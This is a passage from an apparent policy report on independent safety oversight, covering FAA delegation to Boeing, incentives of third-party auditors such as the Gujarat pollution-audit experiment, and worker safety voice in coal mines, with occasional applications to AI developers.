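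The House committee's Democratic majority staff argued that if a compliant plane model could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. They attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. The audit supports the first claim better than the second, because an agency can approve a system it misunderstands without being captured by the company.

### Pressure on delegates

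Boeing surveyed its delegates in November 2016, before the MAX entered service. Of those who answered, 39 percent said they felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

One Boeing delegate told the FAA about having to sit down with a manager and "explain why I can't approve something", according to an August 2021 Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat. Boeing then looked for another employee in the unit who might approve it. A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee about being responsible both for engine tests on the FAA's behalf and for preparing the engines to pass them. The inspector general's auditors found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make delegates independent enough. Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases involving undue pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification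 questions lack of FAA oversight*.

The pressure was probably real and fairly widespread, since the 2016 survey was Boeing's own and government investigators heard similar complaints for years afterwards. But the survey measured perceptions, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer it. Individual accounts also can't show how common the problem was. None of this evidence shows that a delegate approved MCAS because of the pressure.

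The FAA was poorly placed to notice. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the agency's Boeing office had 47 staff to oversee 1,500 Boeing employees. Only 25 of the 47 were engineers or technical project managers, or one for every 60 of those employees, and the office's engineers also had their own certification work to do.

### Reform and the 2024 expert panel

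Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires the FAA to approve each new delegate individually, which restores part of the arrangement that Boeing and the FAA gave up in 2009. Each delegate gets an FAA adviser to talk to directly. Companies face larger penalties for interfering with delegates and must report allegations of interference. For critical systems on airliners, the FAA may not delegate the findings until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

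In 2021 Boeing separated the delegates' management from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the delegates. The expert panel began examining the results in March 2023. It included people from NASA, the FAA, airlines' and manufacturers' unions, and industry.

The panel concluded in February 2024 that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about salary and temporary layoffs. Some engineering delegates had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite the change "on paper". The company supervisor who controlled a delegate's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that delegate's work for the FAA. The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms worked, but Boeing supplied none.

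Some of the pressure on delegates came from the FAA itself. FAA employees told the panel that the agency's managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegates and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A delegate who is overruled after refusing an approval has little reason to refuse the next one. Other FAA staff asked delegates to report on matters outside their delegated work, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers, which put the delegates in an awkward position with their employer.

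The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

The new duty to report interference had only partly worked by then. After Boeing updated its procedures in June 2023, it told the FAA about allegations within seven days, down from an average of almost six months. But the FAA was slow to decide them. It had closed 14 of 34 allegations, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days, so a delegate might wait over a year for a decision.

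### The door plug and the return of certificates

The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for two Boeing models. Only its own inspectors could issue them for the 737 MAX from November 2019, and for the 787 from February 2022 because of poor production quality. Boeing now had to schedule inspections with the FAA, so it could no longer hand a delegate a plane at short notice when a delivery date was close.

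In August 2023, after more than 900 inspections, FAA officials asked to give the task back. The official who drafted the request described a steady improvement in quality, but the agency's 737 data showed that the average number of problems per inspection rose by about 0.09 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, or almost three extra problems per plane over the whole period. Inspectors may have become better at finding faults, but even then the data would not show that quality had improved. When auditors asked for the criteria for returning the task, the FAA said they existed but could not produce them. The managers behind the request didn't know about the open investigations into pressure on delegates.

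On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets. A photograph taken after the repair shows the plug closed with bolts missing in three visible places.

The accident suggests that it isn't enough for a regulator to take back the final certificate. The FAA was issuing every 737 certificate at the time, so a government inspector had passed this plane, but after the cabin wall had covered the plug. An independent delegate at the same stage would probably also have failed to notice that the bolts were missing, so somebody had to check the work while the plug was still visible.

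The FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month and put more inspectors in the factories. In September 2025, according to American Machinist, it sought fines of $3,139,319 for violations in the months around the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule after the delegate had found that the plane did not comply.

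Later that month the FAA (2025) began returning the task to Boeing, and from 29 September the two issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes in alternating weeks. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's whole authorisation for three years from June. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July, because findings over eight months had been comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own. Inspectors would spend more of their time on earlier stages of production. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the production limit had meanwhile risen to 47 a month.

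Alternating weeks are a sensible test, and much better than the evidence behind the 2023 request. If delegates had been overlooking faults under pressure, Boeing's weeks should have produced fewer findings than the FAA's. However, the announcement gave no figures, and the two sides inspected different planes. Delegates also knew that the FAA was comparing them, and managers had a strong reason not to pressure them during the test. Repeating the comparison every year, without notice and on a random sample of planes, would show whether the result lasts.

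There is now political pressure to certify aircraft faster. In September 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked whether the process could move faster and warned of competition from China (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). The 737 MAX 7 had been certified in August after more than eight years. Despite this pressure, the FAA's administrator said on 28 September that the agency would not certify the larger 737-10 until Boeing had resolved a software problem (Airways, *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*). Boeing has begun a review of how it handles certification, with its next airliner in mind.

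### What went wrong with the delegation

Excessive delegation by the FAA can explain at most part of the failure. The share of plans it handed over and the ratio of 60 delegates to each technical overseer both suggest that it delegated too much. But the FAA's engineers could have kept twice as many plans and still delegated MCAS, because they didn't know it was important. The door-plug accident also happened after the FAA had increased its own share of the work.

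A better explanation for the crashes is that the FAA delegated the wrong task. The safety assessment of MCAS was a judgement about how pilots would react to a new system. A mistake would show only once the plane was in service, and could kill everyone on board. The FAA could have checked the crucial assumption by putting airline pilots in a simulator, but only before approving the plane would this have been in time. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which didn't address the problem because the fault was in the design and every correctly built plane had it. The 2020 act's rule on pilot assumptions does address it directly.

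That rule still depends on the FAA knowing which systems are critical, and the agency has to learn much of this from the company. With job protection, a delegate might have felt free to contradict Boeing and tell the FAA in 2013 that the software was new, or in 2016 that it had become more powerful. But a delegate who honestly shared Boeing's assumption about pilots would have approved the system anyway, because job protection only helps people report dangers they have recognised.

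The evidence therefore supports changing which tasks the FAA delegates before changing how many. Protecting delegates is almost as important, because the FAA needs them to speak candidly if it is to choose the tasks well. More overseers would help with both if they had the expertise to question a design and didn't just process more paperwork.

### Delegation and the long safety record

Defenders of delegation point out that flying became much safer while the FAA relied on it. The agency and its predecessors have used private individuals to carry out official checks since the 1920s. Deaths per 100 million passengers on American airlines fell by about 95 percent in the two decades before the MAX crashes. Despite their criticisms, the inspector general's auditors described the agency's historical safety record as excellent.

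The record is strong evidence against the view that company employees can never do this work safely. It is much weaker evidence about the system Boeing used on the MAX. Most of the improvement came under the older arrangement, in which the FAA appointed delegates itself, and better engines, cockpit warnings and pilot training also contributed. Fatal accidents are so rare that a weakness in certification can go unnoticed for years. The American statistics also exclude the two MAX crashes, because both planes belonged to foreign airlines.

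### Checking whether internal staff are independent

The 2024 panel's methods are a useful model for an evaluator. It analysed more than 100 procedures and policies and seven surveys, including surveys from two unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. The documents described a new reporting structure, but the panel learned from interviews that some delegates were still working under the old one. An evaluator needs both documents and interviews, whether the firm makes aircraft, medicines or AI models.

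| Ask for | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Records of appointments and departures | Who chose each monitor, whether the regulator agreed, and why people left |
| Pay, promotion and layoff rankings for several years | Whether monitors who refused approvals did worse than similar colleagues |
| Organisation charts and signed appraisals | Whether the supervisor on the chart is the person who writes the appraisal |
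| A log of refusals and objections | Whether managers took the question to another monitor, and who made the final decision |
| Complaints of interference, with dates | How quickly the firm told the regulator, and how quickly the regulator decided |
| Every version of the main safety analyses | Whether the monitor saw design changes made after the first approval |
| Workload figures and inspection schedules | Whether monitors had enough time, and who set the deadline |
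| Private interviews with monitors at several sites | When they last refused something and what happened next |
| Interviews with monitors who have left or changed jobs | Whether the move followed a dispute |
| Interviews with production managers | What they do when a monitor says no |
| Interviews with the regulator's front-line staff, without their managers | Whether senior officials have overruled them or the monitors |

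A log may show no refusals because the work was excellent or because nobody dared to object. Some Boeing employees told the panel that company lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, so an evaluator should choose the interviewees and ask what the firm told them to expect. It also helps to follow a few disputes from the first objection to the final decision, then check the monitor's pay and job a year later.

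## Choosing, paying and checking outside auditors

An outside auditor doesn't depend on the firm's managers for a salary or promotion, so it escapes much of the pressure that Boeing's delegates described. But the firm usually chooses the auditor, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again. Big American companies can pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year and can fire them, according to *Accounting's Big Lie*, an article by POGO, a US watchdog group.

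This conflict of interest is very common. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited firm hired its auditor directly. A law requiring audits, such as Illinois's for frontier AI developers, creates demand for auditors but does not by itself remove the conflict.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

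An honest report can cost an audit firm a lot of money, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a client's future business is worth $5 million to the firm, and the auditor finds a serious violation. If an honest report carries a 60 percent chance of losing the client, its expected cost to the firm is 0.6 × $5 million, or $3 million.

The regulator can try to offset this with back-checks, which repeat a sample of the inspections. Assume that a back-check always exposes a false report. The auditor does better by telling the truth if:

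chance of a back-check × penalty > chance of losing the client × value of the client

If the regulator back-checks 5 percent of audits, the penalty has to exceed $3 million ÷ 0.05, or $60 million. If it back-checks 20 percent, the minimum falls to $15 million. Many audit firms could not pay $60 million, and a fine larger than everything a firm owns deters it no more than a fine equal to everything it owns.

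If the regulator assigns the auditor, the client can't dismiss it for an unfavorable report, and most of the cost of honesty disappears. Some may remain, because the auditor might hope to sell the client other services. If the chance of losing the $5 million falls to 5 percent, the expected cost of honesty is only $250,000, and much smaller penalties are enough to deter false reports.

| Who chooses the auditor | Expected cost of honesty | Penalty needed with 5% back-checks | Penalty needed with 20% back-checks |
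|---|---|---|---|
| The audited firm | $3 million | $60 million | $15 million |
| The regulator | $250,000 | $5 million | $1.25 million |

If back-checks missed half of the false reports, every penalty in the table would have to double. The calculation also doesn't account for conscience, which keeps some auditors honest even when it loses them money, or for bribery, since a client can still try to bribe an auditor it didn't choose.

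### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a scheme that requires plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An audit team visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. It then sends a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

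The scheme limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and each team to 15 plants a year, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

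The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
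3. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

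Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and true emissions in both groups.

Under the old system, the reports were often false. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, and that 73 percent of plants were in a narrow band just below it. In the back-checks, 59 percent of readings were over the limit. Where wastewater received no further treatment, its biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution, averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30.

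| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 standard deviations too low |

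False reports became about 80 percent less common under the new system. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants in the new one. The improvement therefore can't be due to more honest firms joining the experiment.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system had pollution readings 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than control plants. Almost all of this came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest values, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

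The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

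The same researchers tested extra government inspections at a partly overlapping group of plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report, gives a preliminary analysis in which doubling inspections from two to four a year produced more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, half the estimate for the audit reform. Both estimates are uncertain, so the comparison is only weak evidence that truthful audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

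### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They did find some evidence about the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, although actual pollution was falling. But the bonus started for every treatment plant at once, so another change at that time could have caused part of the jump.

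Random assignment, back-checks and higher fees probably work better together. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee as extra profit and still take no samples. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business, which would work against the back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

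The reform looks affordable. The researchers tentatively estimated its cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, although the cost figure is incomplete and the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might have learned to collude with the people who back-checked them if it had run longer. Better auditors also can't help with plants that don't let them in. Roughly 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit in each year, although some said they were exempt.

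The results apply best to tasks like those in Gujarat, where the law set a numerical limit and a second team could repeat the measurement within days. They therefore support using outside auditors mainly to check compliance. An auditor who judges whether a safety plan is adequate produces no number that a back-check could test, so a regulator would find it much harder to pay for accuracy or punish mistakes.

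### Who pays, and who does the work

Private companies, such as clothing brands, also use auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, though the supplier sometimes pays for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results.

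Audits found an average of 6.5 violations each, such as blocked fire exits, child labour or pay below the minimum wage. The number varied with who paid for the audit and who was on the team.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations found |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
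| The team's most trained member had taken one more course in auditing skills | 0.14 more |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The team's longest-serving member had more experience | More, but with diminishing gains |
| A member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, but possibly due to chance |

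Nobody repeated these audits, so a higher count could come from a more thorough auditor or from a fussier one. The auditing company also didn't assign its teams at random, although its managers said they assigned them mainly by language and availability. The differences are still useful evidence, because there is no obvious reason why a factory would become safer whenever it paid for its own audit.

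The effect of payment is much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat. One likely reason is that buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid had less power over the auditor. Who chooses the auditor may therefore matter more than who pays.

Auditors' skill mattered about as much as who paid them. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses found about one more violation per audit, which is more than the difference between supplier-paid and buyer-paid audits. Short and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gender results. One, from their interviews, is that most factory workers were women and spoke more openly to female auditors. A regulator worried about conflicts of interest can easily overlook practical matters like auditors' training and whether workers will speak openly to them.

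Independence from a factory gives an auditor less reason to hide what it finds there, but it can also make corner-cutting worse, because the auditor may skimp to save money and its distant client may not notice. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found that a global clothing brand's own employees recorded more violations at its suppliers than outside audit firms did. The outside firms did better where the brand's employees also did some of the audits in the same market, and where a different firm had done the previous audit. In a separate study of audits against management standards, Palmarozzo found that auditors working remotely recorded fewer violations than those who visited.

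The brand's employees were independent of the suppliers and worked for a company that wanted to know about problems. A regulator's own inspectors are in a similar position. This is a reason for a regulator to keep doing some audits itself even when it has approved good contractors, so that it can compare the contractors' results with its own.

### Two audits that failed

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. European Union law required a private certifier, known as a notified body, to approve PIP's quality system before the company could sell them. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. They kept the purchases out of the company's records and falsified invoices to show the expected amount of medical silicone.

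TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and approved it each time. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* reports that TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance, never physically inspected an implant and never audited PIP's business records. French authorities received information about possible problems in 2009 and uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then some 300,000 women had received PIP implants (DW, *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*, 2017).

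PIP went bankrupt, so some of the women sued its certifier, TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000. Two German courts rejected her claim, and the country's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required of TÜV. That court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. They did have to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules, and whether they owed patients compensation depended on national law. A Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent, so its liability depended partly on where a patient sued.

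PIP chose and paid its certifier, TÜV, but the way TÜV inspected the factory is enough to explain the failure. An auditor chosen by the regulator would probably have missed the fraud too if it had announced its visits and relied on the documents PIP showed it. Tests on implants from the warehouse would have been more likely to reveal it, although PIP used industrial silicone in only some of them. Later in 2017, the EU adopted a regulation requiring unannounced visits at least once every five years, with tests on samples. At that minimum rate, PIP would have faced about two such visits during the roughly ten years its fraud lasted.

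Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut butter and peanut paste to other food companies. Some of its customers wanted proof that its plant in Blakely, Georgia, was safe, so it paid AIB International to audit the plant. AIB rated the plant "superior" in 2008 after a visit that took less than a day and did not include a test for *Salmonella*. Peanut Corporation had known when the auditor was coming. A *Salmonella* outbreak from its products then made 714 people ill in 2008 and 2009 and may have contributed to nine deaths. The company had shipped some products after its own tests found the bacteria.

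*Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) describes the same conflict of interest in food safety, where suppliers want the cheapest certificate they can get. Nestlé had no such conflict when it sent its own auditors to the Blakely plant in 2002. They found poor hygiene, and Nestlé decided not to buy from the company. The two visits were years apart, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result is consistent with what Palmarozzo found in the clothing industry.

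### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Audit firms often reply that they can't afford to lie for a client, because nobody will pay for a report that nobody believes. The argument has some force. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example has 40 clients worth $5 million each, and would lose all of them, or $200 million, if one false report were exposed. Even a 2 percent chance of exposure then gives lying an expected cost of $4 million, more than the $3 million cost of honesty. If the auditor had only two clients, the chance of exposure would have to be above 30 percent for lying to cost more than honesty. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

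Concern for reputation does little to keep an auditor honest when the people who decide what to report personally gain from keeping one client. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, with annual revenue of more than $9 billion. The American energy company Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, less than 1 percent of that. Andersen still approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and the firm collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came to light. Andersen as a whole had far more to lose than to gain, but Enron mattered much more to the partners in Houston who managed the account.

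Until 2002, American audit firms mostly policed each other through peer review, in which one firm checked another's work. That year, Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work, and can investigate and fine them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors.

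Lukas Löhlein, an accounting researcher, compared studies of the two systems in the LSE Business Review in 2016. Under peer review, reviewers were more likely to criticise a direct competitor, and firms that got a bad review tended to switch reviewers. The same kind of shopping around helped make the Gujarat audits unreliable, although under peer review the customers were auditors themselves.

The research suggested that peer review and government inspection both improved audit quality overall. It did not show that inspection had made major accounting scandals less likely, and the effect of inspection on the four largest firms was unclear. Inspection results improved over time, but Löhlein warned that firms may have learned to prepare their paperwork for the inspectors. Almost half of the small audit firms left the American market after inspections began. Some may have been poor auditors,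 but their departure also gave companies fewer firms to choose from.

Investors and companies' audit committees seemed to make little use of the results of either system. This weakens the argument from reputation, because a careful auditor can't win more business through quality that its customers ignore. Competition may not help either. Short and Toffel's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* reviews earlier studies and finds that auditors tend to be more lenient when they face more competitors, have audited a firm for a long time or can sell it other services.

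Reputation is therefore useful alongside public oversight but a poor substitute for it. It deters bad work by an auditor who has many clients and a real chance of being exposed. A public overseer can raise that chance by inspecting the auditor's work before a disaster happens. In the United States, the period before the PCAOB gives little reason to trust reputation alone, although the record doesn't prove that the PCAOB has prevented disasters.

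### Remedies and their costs

A regulator can change who hires the auditor, how much one client is worth to the auditor, or what happens if the auditor files a false report.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by the regulator | Firms can't shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor has to learn an unfamiliar business, and the regulator has to know which auditors are competent |
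| Pooled fees | Firms can't withhold payment or bargain for a cheap audit | Someone has to set the fee, and proper audits cost more |
| Rotation | A new auditor has fewer friendships to protect and may notice different problems | The previous auditor's knowledge is lost |
| Revenue caps | No single client is worth too much to the auditor | Small and specialist auditors may not qualify |
| Liability | Auditors have more to lose from a false or careless report | Lawsuits are slow, and auditors may refuse the riskiest clients |
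| Back-checks | False reports are more likely to come to light | The regulator pays for some work twice |

Assignment and back-checks should usually come first. Both were part of the Gujarat package. Assignment means an auditor is less likely to lose work for reporting honestly, and back-checks make a false report more likely to be caught. Pooled fees are a natural addition, because a firm that can't choose its auditor could still pressure the auditor by disputing the bill. The Gujarat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, so a regulator should expect firms to complain about the price of a real audit.

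The auditor should keep an assignment long enough to understand the firm. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor has a lot to learn, as in financial auditing. A fixed term that the firm can neither shorten nor renew would give the auditor that time without a reason to please the firm.

Rotation is much less effective if the firm chooses each new auditor. In Gujarat, auditors falsely passed 29 percent of readings despite a three-year limit on keeping the same auditor, because a plant that had to change could pick another lenient one. Congress considered mandatory rotation in 2002, and three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it, but Congress did not adopt it. California does require companies that report greenhouse gas emissions to change verifiers every six years, as Short and colleagues note. Their results suggest that changing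 the individual auditors is worthwhile, although the 4 percent difference is modest.

Liability is useful mainly when the law states what the auditor has to do. The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim partly because the law didn't require TÜV to inspect the implants or visit unannounced. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Shapira (2024) calls on American courts to rethink doctrines such as *in pari delicto*, which can block a company's negligence claim against its own auditor on the ground that the company was also at fault. Shapira also wants shareholders to have better access to documents about auditors' work, because they can't sue over misconduct they never learn about. Even if a claim succeeds, the plaintiff can't collect more than the auditor and its insurers can pay.

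Back-checks are difficult when nobody can repeat the original inspection. One alternative is to give a second auditor the same evidence and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Another is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it, as the drug company's quality manager did by slipping understrength product into the laboratory's samples. An AI developer could give an auditor a model with a known hidden flaw. These tests measure the auditor's skill as well as its honesty, but they work only if the auditor can't tell a test from an ordinary job.

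Some remedies would also need adjusting for an industry with very few firms. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord would get at least a sixth of its income from its largest client, so a cap of 15 percent of revenue from any one client would force it to take other work or close. Assignment would be easier, since a regulator could pay for all six audits from a common levy and choose each auditor individually. But if only a few auditors understood the technology, the regulator would need its own technical staff to do the back-checks, because an auditor asked to check a rival might be competing with it for assignments.

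## Giving workers the power to inspect, object and report

Workers see a factory every shift, while an outside auditor usually sees it for a few days a year. Workers know whether a repair was made and whether colleagues follow the written procedure, so they can contradict management's records. In dangerous industries they also have a personal reason to speak up, because the hazard could kill them. Worker voice is the legal and practical means for employees to inspect, object, stop work or report danger without losing their jobs. A regulator with few inspectors needs worker voice more than one with staff in every plant.

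### How workers can act on a hazard

New Zealand's safety law already gave workers several of these powers when the Pike River coal mine exploded in 2010. The Pike River Royal Commission's *Proposals for reform* (2012) describes how they worked and what they lacked.

Workers could elect a health and safety representative from among themselves. Employers had to give representatives safety information and paid leave for training. A trained representative could issue a notice recommending how to deal with a hazard, and could tell a government inspector about it. But representatives had no right to inspect the workplace or stop dangerous work.

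Workers could also raise hazards through a joint committee with managers. The employer had to adopt a committee's recommendation or explain in writing why not. The law set no deadline, so an employer could put off a recommendation indefinitely without rejecting it.

A check inspector is an experienced worker whom a union appoints and pays to inspect the mines where its members work. Because a mine's managers can't dismiss check inspectors or cut their pay, check inspectors are much more independent than an employee who acts as a representative. By 2010, New Zealand no longer had check inspectors. In the Australian state of Queensland, they could order a mine to suspend work.

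Individual workers could refuse a task they believed was likely to cause them serious harm. If the employer didn't resolve the problem, workers could keep refusing as long as they had reasonable grounds. The known dangers of the job were not grounds for refusal unless the risk had materially increased. A worker therefore had to know about the increase, and might still be afraid to refuse.

### Protecting people who report

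Whistleblower protection allows an employee to tell a regulator about a danger and forbids the employer to retaliate. Employees should be able to go to the regulator first. If they have to tell management first, managers know whom to blame and have time to tidy up the evidence. The law should also protect contractors. It should protect people who are honestly mistaken too, because few employees can prove a danger before anyone has investigated it.

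Remedies have to come quickly. Under the main American workplace safety law, an employee has only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department about retaliation. If the department declines to sue the employer, the employee has no right under that law to do so. American miners have 60 days to complain, and they can return to work while the case continues unless their complaint is frivolous.

An employer can usually find another reason to dismiss a worker who reports a problem, so the burden of proof matters too. Under American aviation law, the worker has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

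The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting to it. In cases with penalties above $1 million, it also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. Rewards may attract weak tips, but they can compensate someone whose career is over, while reinstatement in a hostile workplace may not. Some recent AI laws, including California's, also protect whistleblowers.

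### Union and non-union coal mines

The most detailed evidence on worker voice comes from American coal mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared injuries at 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010. Of these mines, 355 had a union for at least part of the period. Safety committees from the main union, the United Mine Workers of America, carried out their own inspections and accompanied government inspectors. Under the union's contract, they could shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases.

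The study adjusted for hours worked and for the mine's size, age, productivity, location and past penalties, among other things. The table shows how union mines differed from non-union ones.

| Outcome | All mines | Largest quarter of mines | Mines that gained or lost a union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% fewer | 69% fewer | 62% fewer |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and burns | 24% fewer | 30% fewer | 10% fewer, possibly due to chance |
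| Other injuries, such as strains | 35% more | 25% more | 38% more |
| All reported injuries | 15% more | No difference | 21% more |

The results point in opposite directions because of how mines report injuries. A mine can hardly hide a death, and a fracture is difficult to ignore. The record of a strained back depends on the miner's own account, and a non-union miner may be afraid to report it. Union miners may also claim for some injuries that others would ignore. A regulator that ranked mines by total reported injuries would therefore have thought the union mines more dangerous, although fewer people died in them.

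Union and non-union mines may also have differed in ways the study couldn't measure. Most researchers think miners are more likely to unionise where the work is dangerous, which would make unions look less effective than they are. But the worst employers might be the best at keeping unions out, which would make unions look more effective than they are. Comparing the same mine with and without a union should help, but only 164 mines gained or lost a union, and about half went through a major disruption around the same time.

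More frequent or tougher government inspections of union mines could also explain part of the difference. Morantz doubts that they explain much of it, because the gap in enforcement was smallest at large mines, where the safety difference was greatest.

The evidence that unions made large mines safer is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for deaths runs from a 29 percent reduction to an 83 percent reduction. The benefit seems to have taken a long time to appear. Studies of the 1970s generally found no reduction in injuries at union mines, and the difference in traumatic injuries became clear only after 1998. Morantz's preferred explanation is that the union needed years to train enough people to use their powers, so a regulator that creates safety representatives should also pay for their training.

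### Evidence from inspections and from Britain

Unions may also improve safety by making the government enforce its rules. Weil (1991), in *Enforcing OSHA*, studied American factories in 1985 using records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator. According to Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace Safety Enforcement*, Weil found that union and non-union factories differed greatly in their chance of being inspected, workers' participation in inspections, the violations cited and the penalties. However, these differences might have arisen because union factories had more hazards.

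Sojourner and Yang (2022) reduced this problem by comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with those where it narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. A union win increased inspections, violations and penalties by about 8 percent of a standard deviation each, a modest effect. The share of inspections that a labour representative attended rose by 27 percentage points. This is better evidence of cause and effect than Weil's comparison, but it measures enforcement and doesn't show that fewer people were hurt.

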